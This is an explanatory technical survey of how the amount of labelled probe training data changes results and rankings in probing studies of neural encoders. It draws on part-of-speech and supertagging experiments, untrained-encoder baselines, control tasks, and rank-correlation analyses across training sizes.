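# How the amount of probe training data affects probing comparisons

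## What does a probing comparison measure, and where does the amount of training data enter?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal vectors of a neural network to find out what can be predicted from them. The network stays fixed while the probe is trained. If a simple classifier can tell from the vector for a word whether that word is a noun or a verb, then the vectors carry information about parts of speech, even if nobody trained the network to label them. The method took shape in the mid-2010s in work on language and images, and is still widely used. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained probes on 19 saved stages of Pythia, an open family of language models, to find out when various concepts become readable. Developers also use probes as low-compute monitors on deployed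 chat models, which Checkervarty (2026) studies in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*.

Most probing studies compare one network with another, or an early layer with a late one. Which one does better can depend on the number of labelled examples used to train the probe, which is part of the experimental setup rather than a property of the network.

### One experiment, step by step

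The standard example is part-of-speech tagging, the task of giving each word in a sentence its grammatical category. The usual dataset is the Penn Treebank, a collection of Wall Street Journal text in which every word has one of 45 tags. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, illustrate the task with the sentence "Soon she was running the office", whose tags are adverb, pronoun, past-tense verb, present participle, determiner and noun. "Running" can be a noun in other sentences, so its tag can be determined only from the neighbouring words.

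The experimenter first chooses an encoder, the network under study, and freezes its weights so they don't change during the experiment. Many of the studies from 2018 to 2020 used ELMo, a recurrent language model. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) used a version pretrained on 5.5 billion words. The experimenter then runs each sentence through the encoder and stores one vector per word from one chosen layer. This vector, which is 1,024 numbers long in ELMo, is the word's representation. In the layers above the word embeddings, it depends on the whole sentence, so "running" gets a different vector in each sentence.

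The simplest kind of probe is linear. It multiplies the vector h by a matrix W, adds a vector of constants b, and converts the 45 resulting numbers into probabilities, softmax(Wh + b). Training adjusts the roughly 46,000 numbers in W and b to give the correct tags in the training sentences high probability. The experimenter then runs the probe on words from held-out sentences and scores it.

The score may be accuracy, the share of words for which the probe gave the correct tag the highest probability, or loss, the average of −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct tag. Unlike accuracy, loss depends on how confident the probe was. A probe that gives 45 tags equal probability has a loss of about 5.5 bits per word. One that always gives the correct tag a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit, and one that always gives it a probability of 1 has a loss of zero.

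### What researchers compare and what they conclude

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, describe a comparison as a pair of configurations, each with a task, an encoder and a probe. The two usually differ in only one of these. Zhang and Bowman changed the encoder, training recurrent networks of similar design on translation, language modelling and two other objectives, with text of the same kind and quantity. They concluded from the probe scores that networks learn more syntax from language modelling than from the other objectives. Other studies compare layers of the same network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, report linear-probe accuracies of 97.2% on ELMo's first recurrent layer and 96.6% on its second. A third common comparison is between a trained network and one with random weights, to see what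 training contributed.

The probing procedure is clearer than the meaning of a good score. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) state the usual inference for verb tense: if the classifier succeeds, the encoder "is storing readable tense information" in its vectors. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) found researchers inferring the "quality" of a representation, or the "readability" or "extractability" of a property, often without defining these terms, and taking a low score to mean that the property was missing or unusable. He thought absolute claims about quality were hard to make, but claims that a property is easier to extract from one representation than from another seemed achievable with better controls and metrics. If so, conclusions from probing rest mainly on comparisons, and it is important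 to know what can change their results.

### The score as a function

Belinkov writes a probing score as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P), where g is the probe, f is the encoder, D_O is the data used to train the encoder, and D_P is the labelled dataset used to train and test the probe. The score depends on all four, so a score of 87.8 reported for an encoder also reflects the probe and the probing dataset. Belinkov added that the effect of the probing dataset, including its size, was "not well studied".

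To isolate size, it helps to use the notation of Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, lightly adapted. Let φ be the function that turns an input x into its representation, so that φ stands for an encoder and a layer together. Let A be the whole training procedure for the probe: its architecture, its optimiser, its settings. Draw n labelled examples at random from the task, call them Dₙ, and train a probe p̂ on their representations. Then

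L(A, φ, n) = E over Dₙ of [ E over (x, y) of [ −log p̂(y | φ(x)) ] ].

The inner average is over fresh examples and gives the loss of one probe. The outer average is over all possible training sets of size n, so the result does not depend on which one was drawn. The distribution of the pairs (x, y) represents the task. A plot of L against n, with A and φ held fixed, is a learning curve.

A typical conclusion reads "φ₁ encodes part of speech better than φ₂". It has no n in it. The evidence for it, however, is that L(A, φ₁, n) is smaller than L(A, φ₂, n) at whatever n the dataset happened to supply. The ordinary remedy for a nuisance variable is to hold it equal on both sides, and nearly all probing studies do. This makes the contest fair without making the result general, much as a race over the same distance for everyone is fair but will favour a sprinter at 100 metres and someone else at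 40 kilometres. (A statistician might prefer to call this an interaction between n and φ and keep "confound" for a variable that differs between the two sides. The damage to the conclusion is the same.)

Whitney and colleagues constructed a case where the ranking of two representations reverses completely as the amount of training data grows. The label is a fixed arithmetic function of a string of bits. One representation is the label itself with some of its values flipped at random, and the other is the raw string. A probe on the flipped label reaches its best accuracy at once and doesn't improve with more data. A probe on the raw string, with a suitable learning procedure, does no better than chance until it has enough examples to learn the function, after which it makes almost no errors. Two experimenters who each train both probes on the same amount of data could therefore reach opposite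 conclusions if one uses a little data and the other uses a lot.

### Four quantities that are easy to mix up

Probing papers contain several numbers that a reader might take for "the amount of data", and their terms can add to the confusion. For example, Whitney and colleagues call the probe's training examples the "evaluation dataset", which a reader could mistake for a test set.

The encoder's pretraining data determine φ, so changing them changes what is being probed. Zhang and Bowman varied the amount of pretraining data by training encoders on 1, 5, 15 and 63 million sentences. They separately varied n, the amount of probe training data, by using all, 10% or 1% of the labelled sentences.

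The size of the test set determines how precisely an experimenter can estimate L(A, φ, n) or the corresponding accuracy, but the test set does not affect the loss itself. An accuracy of 97% measured on the 56,684 test words of the Penn Treebank has a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points, assuming the words are independent. Measured on 500 items, the same accuracy has a standard error of about 0.8 points, which is more than the gap between the two ELMo layers. In practice, training and test sizes often change together. Zhu and colleagues found that 1,024 test items were too few to distinguish the language model BERT reliably from the older GloVe word vectors on a tense task, and that 4,096 were enough. But they kept four training examples for every test item, so the probes tested on 4,096 items had also learned from four times as much data.

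The probe's own size is part of A. A linear probe on ELMo has about 46,000 parameters, and a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units has over a million. Probe size is tied to n by design as well as by theory. Conneau and colleagues wanted large training sets so that they could train classifiers with many parameters, in case the encoder stored a property in some non-linear form. Probe size can also change unintentionally, because it depends on the length of the encoder's vectors. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, BERT's vectors have 768 numbers and those of the sentence encoder InferSent have 4,096, so the same kind of linear probe is more than five times as large on InferSent.

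### How large n is in practice

Probing studies have no customary amount of training data. Conneau and colleagues gave each of their ten sentence-level tasks, now part of a toolkit called SentEval, 100,000 training sentences, with another 10,000 each for validation and testing. The smallest datasets in the survey by Zhu and colleagues, for commonsense tasks, have 183 and 283 items in total. Recent work on monitoring uses small training sets because real examples of the monitored behaviour are scarce. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) concentrates on 1 to 10 examples of what the probe should detect, with or without a large number of ordinary examples.

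| Probing task | Examples for training the probe | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging, edge-probing suite | 2,070,382 words | Voita and Titov |
| Part-of-speech tagging, Penn Treebank | 950,028 words (39,832 sentences) | Voita and Titov |
| Part-of-speech tagging, Universal Dependencies | about 128,000 words (Finnish); 3,000 (Marathi) | Zhu and colleagues |
| SentEval, each task | 100,000 sentences | Conneau and colleagues |
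| Relation classification, edge-probing suite | 6,851 sentences | Voita and Titov |
| oLMpics reasoning tasks | 1,004 to 5,317 items | Zhu and colleagues |
| Monitoring of conversations | 10 to 590 conversations | Checkervarty |
| Spam detection with scarce positives | 1 to 10 spam emails, with up to 1,750 others | Tyagi and Heimersheim |

Even within the edge-probing suite, a collection of tasks about words and phrases, the number of training examples n varies by a factor of 300 between tasks. A study that ranks layers on every task in such a suite therefore compares them at a different point on the learning curve for each task.

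Raw counts of training data can also mislead. SentEval's 100,000 sentences give a probe 50,000 examples per class when it must detect whether two adjacent words have been swapped, but only 100 per class when it must identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contains. Words from the same sentence are not independent, so 950,028 tagged words carry less information than the same number of words picked from unrelated sentences. Tasks differ in how much data they need. In Checkervarty's experiments, probes reached half of their eventual improvement after a median of 22 samples for recognising high-stakes situations and 164 for recognising whether a reply followed the user's instruction.

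### Baselines and controls

Since a bare accuracy says little, researchers set it against reference points, four of which recur throughout this literature.

An untrained encoder has the same architecture as the network under study but random weights. Experimenters train a probe on it as a baseline, and credit training with whatever the trained encoder scores above that baseline. Studies differ in how much they randomise. Zhang and Bowman drew all the weights at random, while Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the network above them, which gives a stronger baseline. When probe training data is plentiful, these baselines score surprisingly close to trained encoders. Newer architectures still need the check. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a probe on a fully randomised BERT reached non-trivial accuracy at telling positive from negative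 film reviews.

The word-type majority baseline uses no encoder. It gives each word its most frequent tag in the probe's training data, so "running" gets the same tag everywhere, and words absent from the vocabulary share a single default. Its score also depends on n. On a harder tagging task with 1,327 grammatical categories, Zhang and Bowman measured it at 62.3% with 1% of the training data, 68.3% with 10% and 71.6% with all of it.

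Hewitt and Liang introduced the control task, which keeps the encoder but replaces the labels. Each word type is randomly assigned one tag that it keeps in every sentence, so "running" might always be labelled a determiner. Because the tags are random, linguistic knowledge doesn't help predict them. A probe can score well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag, so it can beat chance only on words that occurred in its training data.

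Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points, while a probe with a hidden layer had a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Wang and colleagues use selectivity to measure how readable a concept is in Pythia. Selectivity discounts memorisation, but both accuracies come from probes trained on a particular number of examples, and a larger training set gives the probe on the control task more words to memorise.

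## Why do untrained encoders nearly catch up when the probe has plenty of data?

Given enough labelled examples, a probe on an untrained encoder can tag parts of speech almost as accurately as a probe on a trained one. Zhang and Bowman found this in 2018 while comparing training objectives. They also found that the gap widens sharply when the probe has little data, and suggested that a probe with plenty of data compensates for the encoder's lack of training by memorising.

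### Zhang and Bowman's experiment

All the encoders were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), recurrent networks that process a sentence one word at a time and update a vector at each step. Zhang and Bowman trained them on four objectives: predicting the next word (language modelling), translating English sentences into German, generating a neighbouring sentence from the same text (skip-thought), and reproducing the input sentence (autoencoding). They matched the training text across objectives, although they had only 5 million sentence pairs for translation.

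In most of these encoders, each layer represents every word with 1,000 numbers, 500 from reading the sentence forwards and 500 from reading it backwards. The bidirectional language model, which did best, consists of two separate language models, one for each direction. The untrained encoders kept their random starting weights, which lay between −0.1 and 0.1.

The probe was a small network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. Its two tasks were part-of-speech tagging and supertagging, the harder task, which has 1,327 categories. These categories come from combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), a theory in which a word's category specifies what the word combines with. "The" has the category NP/N, meaning it takes a noun (N) on its right to form a noun phrase (NP). In "she was running the office", "running" has the category (S\NP)/NP, meaning it takes a noun phrase on its right, the object,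 and then another on its left, the subject, to form a sentence (S). Correct supertags determine most of a sentence's structure, so supertagging depends more on the surrounding words than part-of-speech tagging does.

The full probe training set has about 40,000 labelled sentences (about 950,000 words), the 10% set has about 4,000 (about 95,000 words), and the 1% set has about 400 (about 9,500 words). The table gives accuracies for the better layer of the bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences, for the first recurrent layer of an untrained encoder, and for the word-type majority baseline.

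| Task | Predictor | All sentences | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Language model | 96.9 | 96.1 | 94.8 |
| | Untrained encoder | 93.7 | 90.5 | 74.5 |
| | Majority baseline | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 |
| Supertags | Language model | 93.1 | 90.1 | 83.9 |
| | Untrained encoder | 85.4 | 77.0 | 60.9 |
| | Majority baseline | 71.6 | 68.3 | 62.3 |

With all the data, the untrained encoder is 3.2 points behind the language model on parts of speech and 7.7 points behind on supertags. With 1% of the data, the gaps grow to 20.3 and 23.0 points. That cut in data lowers the language model's part-of-speech score by 2.1 points and the untrained encoder's by 19.2.

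The untrained encoder looks less impressive if one counts errors. Even with all the data, the probe makes about twice as many errors on the untrained encoder as on the language model: 6.3% against 3.1% for parts of speech, and 14.6% against 6.9% for supertags. With 1% of the data, the ratio rises from about 2 to almost 5 for parts of speech, but only from 2.1 to 2.4 for supertags. The supertag gap therefore grows only modestly as a ratio when the probe has less data, even though it grows greatly in percentage points.

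When the probe trains on all the data, the untrained encoder beats the majority baseline, which ignores context, by 3.8 points on parts of speech and 13.8 on supertags, so the random vectors must give the probe useful information about the context. With 1% of the data, the untrained encoder falls below the baseline by 7.3 points on parts of speech and 1.4 on supertags. A second untrained encoder, with different random weights, was only 0.3 below on supertags. The same tables also show untrained encoders overtaking autoencoders as the probe's data grows.

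### How memorising could stand in for training

The embedding layer, below the recurrent layers, is the easiest place to see what labelled data can replace. It gives each word a single vector, which is the same in every sentence. In an untrained network these vectors are random, so they distinguish "office" from "building" but make the two no more alike than any other pair of words. The probe can therefore learn a word's tag only from labelled examples of that word.

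With all the training sentences, the probe on untrained embeddings reaches 90.2% on parts of speech, about the same as the majority baseline. The probe on the language model's trained embeddings does hardly better, at 90.6%, because each word has only one vector and so can get only one tag. With 1% of the sentences, the trained embeddings still give 89.7%, but the untrained ones give only 79.1%. This is probably because language-model training gives similar vectors to words with similar uses, so a probe that has learned the tag of "office" can guess the tag of "building" without seeing "building" in its training data.

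Zhang and Bowman proposed that the untrained encoder does so well because the probe recovers neighbouring words from the encoder's vectors and memorises configurations of words with their tags. In the recurrent layers, the LSTM computes each vector from the current word and the previous vector. If the weights are random but fixed, different sequences of words still generally produce different vectors, so a vector can identify a word together with its neighbours. From enough examples, a probe can learn that "running" between "was" and "the" is a present participle, and it will give the right tag when a similar configuration appears in a new sentence.

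This explanation also accounts for the collapse at 1%. Few of the configurations in the test sentences will have occurred among the 9,500 training words. The random context also changes a word's vector from sentence to sentence, which makes it harder for the probe to recognise even the word itself. With this little data, the untrained first layer scored 74.5% on parts of speech, while the untrained embeddings below it scored 79.1%.

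Engineers already used random networks this way. In reservoir computing, an older technique used in speech recognition and time-series prediction, they keep a recurrent network's random weights fixed and train only the classifier that takes its activations as input.

### Testing the explanation

To test part of this explanation, Zhang and Bowman trained new probes to take one word's vector and predict the word a fixed distance away. Given the vector for "NLP" in "I love NLP" and a distance of two words back, the probe should output "I". The possible outputs were about 1,000 words, each occurring 100 to 1,000 times in the corpus. Probes on untrained encoders did better than probes on any trained encoder. The first layer was best for immediate neighbours, and the second was usually better for words further away.

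The untrained vectors therefore contain the information that a memorising probe would need. If accurate tagging came only from knowing the neighbouring words, the untrained encoders should have outperformed the trained ones at tagging as well. But the language model did better than they did at every training-set size, so its vectors must give the probe more than the identity of the neighbours.

A tagging probe that can recover neighbouring words might learn general rules from them rather than memorise, for example that a word between "the" and "of" is usually a noun. Learning such rules could also take many examples. Zhang and Bowman did not check whether the untrained encoder's correct answers were concentrated on configurations that appeared in the training sentences. Their list of possible answers also leaves out the most common words, such as "the", which are probably among the most helpful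 neighbours for tagging.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, came closer to a direct test. They used BERT and RoBERTa, two similar transformers, in which every word's vector draws on all the other words at once rather than one after another. They used 17 datasets to train probes on these models and on untrained copies. Then they removed the test items that a probe could get right by remembering the label of the same word or phrase in the training data.

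In the Penn Treebank this removed 97.1% of the test words and left about 1,600. (Ray Choudhury and Kalra describe the removed words as having only one label in the training data. That is hard to reconcile with a majority baseline of about 90%, which ought then to reach at least 97%. The figure would make more sense as the share of test words that had occurred in training at least once with the correct tag.)

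On the remaining words, the untrained encoders did very badly. With a hidden-layer probe, untrained BERT dropped from about 83% to 48.8%, while pretrained BERT dropped from about 97% to 84.3%. With a linear probe, untrained BERT scored 24.8% and pretrained BERT 83.3%. Most of the untrained encoder's apparent success came from words whose tags the probe could have memorised. This is good evidence that the probe memorises the tags of single words, but it doesn't show how much the probe also memorises about their neighbours. Ray Choudhury and Kalra kept n fixed, so they did not test whether memorisation grows with the training set.

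Memorisation does not fully explain the results on the other datasets. In 11 of the 17, removing the memorisable items hurt the untrained encoders more than the pretrained ones. It did not in the Penn Treebank version of a task where the probe must decide whether two words are directly linked in the sentence's grammatical structure. After the removal, untrained BERT still scored 80.1% with a hidden-layer probe, against 86.7% for pretrained BERT, so something other than remembered labels must explain the untrained encoder's high score.

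### Sentence and speech encoders

Untrained encoders have done well in studies of many other settings. Most of these studies used a single amount of probe training data, so they measure the gap between trained and untrained encoders at that amount but don't show whether it would widen with less data.

Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, measured how much sentence encoders gain from training. They compared two trained encoders, InferSent and SkipThought, with three kinds of random encoder built on pretrained word vectors. The first multiplies each word's vector by a random matrix and pools the results, ignoring word order. The second is an LSTM with random weights. The third is an echo state network, a random recurrent network whose settings keep the influence of earlier words from building up. On ten practical tasks such as judging sentiment, InferSent beat the best random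 encoder by an average of only 1.7 points, and SkipThought averaged 0.4 points less than the best random encoder.

They also ran the ten SentEval probing tasks, half of which appear below.

| Probing task | Random projection | Random LSTM | Echo state network | InferSent | SkipThought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words is in the sentence | 97.1 | 94.1 | 92.4 | 93.5 | 79.9 |
| Tense of the main verb | 86.3 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 90.2 |
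| Number of the subject | 81.5 | 84.0 | 82.3 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
| Whether two adjacent words are swapped | 49.8 | 55.2 | 62.9 | 57.3 | 69.4 |
| Whether two clauses are swapped | 54.1 | 63.1 | 60.3 | 65.8 | 68.9 |

The random encoders were most competitive on tasks where particular words indicate the answer. Random projection was the best encoder at detecting which word a sentence contains, but it was close to chance at detecting swapped words, which requires information about word order. This fits Zhang and Bowman's finding that random networks preserve word identity well.

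But these encoders were only partly untrained. Their pretrained word vectors already put similar words close together, so the probe did not have to learn each word separately. The comparison with SkipThought is also uneven, because SkipThought had older and probably worse word vectors. Wieting and Kiela trained their probes only on SentEval's full training sets.

On the practical tasks, they varied the length of the random vectors from 512 to 24,576 numbers. Longer vectors usually gave better results. They had expected this because of Thomas Cover's 1965 theorem that a linear classifier is more likely to be able to separate classes when the data are mapped non-linearly into a space with many dimensions. A longer vector also gives the probe more weights to train, which increases its capacity to memorise.

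Random weights preserve different information in different architectures. Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, probed three models that process speech: a transformer for speech recognition, a recurrent network for the same task, and a recurrent network that matches spoken captions to pictures. One probe predicted the phoneme, the basic speech sound, at a single moment in the recording. For the recurrent networks, this probe scored not much higher on the trained version than on the untrained one, whereas for the transformer it scored far higher on the trained version.

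They suggested that a random recurrent layer can make a phoneme easier to identify because it mixes the features of the present moment with those of the moment just before, adding local context. Accuracy on the untrained recurrent networks was higher in the upper layers, which fits this explanation. A random transformer layer mixes in every moment of the recording, which would obscure the local signal, and accuracy on the untrained transformers stayed flat from layer to layer.

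The choice of probe mattered too. When Chrupała and colleagues averaged the vectors over a whole utterance and asked which phonemes it contained, training the encoders made a clear difference for all three models. Averaging a random recurrent network's vectors leaves values near zero, which give a probe little to use. They trained every probe on half of their data, so the gap between trained and untrained encoders varied here with the architecture and the probe rather than the share of data.

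### Random transformers in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies still find high scores on untrained transformers, and one attributes them to memorisation by the probe. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that probes trained to compare two numbers scored between 0.86 and 0.89 on untrained language models (step 0). The test pairs were new, but the individual numbers had appeared in other pairs during the probe's training. The probe could therefore learn an approximate value for each number from its token (the unit of text that the model takes as input) and compare the two values itself. When the experimenters shuffled the labels, scores stayed below 0.56. The paper concludes that the probe's success is not evidence that the model encodes the comparison.

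In other cases, the probe can predict the label from the input itself, without memorising examples. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a probe that distinguishes passages a language model has memorised from passages it has not. A network with random weights has memorised no text, yet it gave about three fifths of the pretrained model's average effect (0.188 against 0.323). The effect in the random network was largest in the first layer and had disappeared by the sixth. The probe was presumably detecting differences between the two sets of passages that don't depend on what the network has learned.

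*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) gives a more extreme example, from a network trained to design molecules. The experimenters ran linear probes for chemical properties on the trained network and an untrained copy, using the same 32,054 molecules. Every score on the untrained copy was within 0.036 of the trained one. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.581 and 0.586, and for molecular size and weight the untrained copy was slightly ahead. Training had clearly changed the network, since only the trained version could generate good molecules. But the description of the atoms that both versions receive already contains most of the information needed to predict these properties.

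An "untrained" control may also contain trained parts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an experiment in which probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small Pythia model. The experimenters randomised the transformer layers but kept the trained embeddings. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and probes on the output of the last random layer still explained about 38%. The geographic information in this control came from training, so its high score doesn't show that a probe can succeed without a trained network.

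The studies above each used a single n. So did the same paper's experiments with BERT, but their small training sets make them a useful check on Zhang and Bowman. In one, the experimenters trained linear part-of-speech probes on BERT and on 100 copies with random weights, using only 500 labelled sentences for training and testing together. Only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. In Zhang and Bowman's 1% condition, which had about 400 training sentences, the untrained encoder was 20 points behind. In another BERT experiment, with 1,000 film-review sentences, no layer did significantly better than the random copies at detecting sentiment. So an untrained encoder can be hard to beat even when n is small. For parts of speech, the paper's explanation is that the token embeddings already provide much of the information, which survives the random layers.

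In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) compared six models pretrained on EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, with their untrained counterparts. On each of two tasks, recognising sleep stages and recognising emotions, three of the six pretrained models did no better than their untrained counterparts with all the labels. On three other datasets, they repeated the comparison with 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the training labels.

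In general, pretraining didn't help EEG models most with 10% of the labels, although it should have if they behaved like Zhang and Bowman's encoders. The pretrained model's advantage was at least 0.02 larger with 10% of the labels than with all of them in only five of 18 combinations of model and dataset. In three of those five, the pretrained model was still behind its twin, but by less than with all the labels. The clearest case in the expected direction was the model LaBraM on a dataset for detecting Alzheimer's disease, where the advantage grew from 0.067 with all the labels to 0.149 with 10%.

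This is weak evidence against a general effect of n. The scores are noisy, since Jeon and colleagues found that two untrained copies of the same model differed by 0.03 on average. The three datasets are also small, with 347 to 2,880 training examples, so even the full sets may contain little to memorise. Unlike words, stretches of brain activity also do not recur exactly. If Zhang and Bowman's explanation is right, extra labels should help an untrained encoder most in tasks like tagging, where most of the words in the test set also occur in the training set.

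## How much do rankings of encoders and layers shift with the probe's training size?

When labels are scarce, a trained encoder may only widen its lead over an untrained one. Sometimes the order changes, so comparisons using 400 and 40,000 labelled sentences would have different winners. The appendix to Zhang and Bowman's paper, which lists every encoder and layer separately, shows several such reversals.

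### Reversals among recurrent encoders

The table shows supertagging accuracies for four of the encoders. Some of the translation and autoencoding networks have attention, which lets the part of the network that produces the output use the encoder's vector for each input word.

| Encoder | Layer | All sentences | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1 | 85.4 | 77.0 | 60.9 |
| Forward language model, 63 million sentences | better of the two | 84.9 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
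| Autoencoder, 5 million sentences, no attention | 1 | 83.7 | 77.9 | 68.7 |
| Translation, 5 million sentences, attention | 1 | 91.6 | 88.2 | 81.2 |
| | 2 | 92.2 | 88.9 | 77.3 |

The untrained encoder beats the best forward language model by half a point when the probe is trained on all the labelled sentences, but loses by 15.3 points when the probe is trained on 1% of them. The full-data scores alone might suggest that training a language model on 63 million sentences does not help with supertagging.

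That conclusion would also be wrong for a second reason. The forward language model reads only from left to right, while the untrained encoder reads in both directions. In "she was running the office", the supertag of "running" depends on the object that follows it, which the forward model has not yet read. The untrained encoder's vector contains some information about those later words, and a probe trained on enough labels can use it.

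The autoencoder and the untrained encoder both read in both directions, so reading direction doesn't confound their comparison. The untrained encoder leads by 1.7 points when the probe trains on all the sentences, but trails by 0.9 with 10% of them and by 7.8 with 1%. Zhang and Bowman infer that autoencoders learn some structure that helps when labels are scarce, but little of the richer syntax.

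The ranking of layers can also change. In the translation encoder, layer 2 leads layer 1 by 0.6 points with all the probe training data but trails by 3.9 with 1% of it. In the version of the encoder trained on 1 million sentences, layer 2 goes from leading by 0.2 points to trailing by 1.9.

Most of these figures come from single runs. Only the untrained encoder has two versions, and their first-layer supertag scores differ by 0.1 points when the probe trains on all the data and by 1.1 points when it trains on 1%. Noise of that size could not produce a 15-point gap, but it makes a single reversal between layers less certain.

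The layer result is more convincing across the whole set of encoders. When the probe was trained on all the sentences, layer 2 led on supertags in ten of the 28 trained encoders, by at most 0.6 points. With 1% of the sentences, layer 1 led in six of those ten and tied with layer 2 in one. None of the other 18 encoders switched in the opposite direction. Chance alone is unlikely to move every change the same way, but a peculiarity of the 1% sample could affect many encoders at once.

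The paper's main finding holds at all three probe training sizes. With both encoders trained on 5 million sentences, the bidirectional language model beats the translation encoder on both tasks. Its lead on supertags is 0.4 points with all the probe's training data, 0.7 with 10% and 1.8 with 1%. Whitney and colleagues, however, report rankings that reverse as the probe's training size changes, both between layers of ELMo and between representations of handwritten digits.

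### Seven sentence encoders at six training sizes

The most systematic test comes from Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*. They wanted to probe encoders in languages with little labelled text, so they needed to know how many training examples a probe needs to give reliable results. They first studied this in English, where they could vary the number of examples freely.

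They compared seven sentence encoders. Two pool word vectors, one by averaging them and the other by concatenating their averages, minima and maxima. A third is an LSTM with random weights. The other four are InferSent, QuickThought, the translation-based LASER, and BERT with its last-layer vectors averaged. The nine tasks include predicting sentence length and parse tree depth, detecting swapped words, and judging whether the verb agrees with its subject.

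Four kinds of probe were trained for each task: logistic regression, a neural network with a hidden layer, a random forest (a collection of decision trees) and naive Bayes, a simple method that treats the numbers in a vector as independent. Each probe was trained on 2,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 or 100,000 examples and tested on another 10,000.

To compare two training sizes, they computed the correlation between the seven encoders' scores at one size and their scores at the other, then averaged it over the nine tasks. The table shows the results for Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the encoders. It is 1 if the two orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

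| Probe | Average over pairs of sizes | Least similar pair of sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-layer network | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Logistic regression | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Random forest | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.63 | 0.17 |

These correlations are easier to judge as changes in rank. For seven encoders without ties, Spearman's correlation is 1 − Σd²/56, where d is the number of places each encoder moves. If two adjacent encoders swap places, the correlation is 0.96. If one encoder moves three places and those it passes shift by one, it is 0.79, close to the averages for the first three probes. If the second-best encoder drops to last and the others keep their order, it is 0.46, a little below the minima for those probes. If the best encoder drops to last instead, it is 0.25, still higher than the minimum for naive Bayes.

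So two studies that use logistic regression will usually agree on the broad order of encoders but may disagree substantially about one of them. The minima are averages over nine tasks, so agreement on some individual tasks must be lower.

Eger and colleagues then averaged each size's correlations with all the sizes. The least stable sizes were 2,000 and 100,000, and the most stable were 10,000 and 20,000. SentEval's standard training set has 100,000 examples, so it is one of the least stable sizes. But this result follows partly from the choice of sizes. If rankings drift gradually as data is added, the smallest and largest sizes tested will agree least with the rest. In a study that ran from 20,000 to a million examples, 100,000 might well have been among the most stable.

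The type of probe mattered more than the training size. Averaged across sizes, logistic regression had a correlation of 0.79 with the hidden-layer network, 0.64 with the random forest, and only 0.20 with naive Bayes. The correlation here is Pearson's, which uses the scores rather than the ranks.

To choose a setting for the other languages, Eger and colleagues identified, for each task, the ranking with the most support among the 24 combinations of probe and training size. They then scored each combination out of 9 by how closely it matched those rankings. Logistic regression with 10,000 examples scored highest (7.6), followed by logistic regression with 20,000 (7.3) and a random forest with 100,000 (7.2).

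### Why the stable setting may not be the right one

In this procedure, a combination scores well if many of the others agree with it, so its score depends on which others the experimenter tried. If the learning curves of two encoders cross at 50,000 examples, five of the six sizes lie below the crossing, and most combinations will favour the encoder that does better with little data. If the experimenter had tried six sizes between 60,000 and a million, most would have favoured the other encoder.

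Logistic regression and the hidden-layer network tend to agree, so the ranking they share counts twice among the four probes. Nobody has an independent measure of how much syntax each encoder contains, so the winning encoder can't be checked against one. Eger and colleagues warn that their region of stability is not a "region of truth". When they probed Turkish, Russian and Georgian with logistic regression and roughly 10,000 examples, the results often did not correlate with the English ones, which they took as a further challenge to the region they had found.

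Seven encoders are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely. If they are treated as a random sample, a Pearson correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.12 to 0.97. Eger and colleagues replaced a correlation with zero if its p-value exceeded 0.2, a lenient threshold they chose because they had few encoders. With seven points, this sets any Pearson correlation weaker than about 0.55 to zero, which lowers the average where the true agreement is moderate and raises it where two settings disagree.

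Correlations will also be higher when the encoders include both weak baselines and strong models than when they all perform about equally well, because the baselines rank last at every training size. A researcher choosing between two good encoders can therefore expect a less stable ranking than these averages suggest.

### Evidence from vision

Researchers who train image encoders without labels usually rank them by the accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Resnick, Zhan and Bruna (2019), in *Probing the State of the Art*, showed that these rankings do not hold for other tasks. The encoder AMDIM beat CorrFlow by 28 points at classifying small images into ten classes, but CorrFlow was better at finding when an action starts and ends in gymnastics videos. An untrained copy of a third encoder, TimeCycle, scored 81.3% on the ten-class task,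 while the trained version scored 67.2%.

These experiments changed the task, the probe and the dataset together, so they can't isolate the effect of the number of labels. But Resnick and colleagues concluded that the field should measure how many examples an encoder needs to transfer successfully, instead of how well it transfers.

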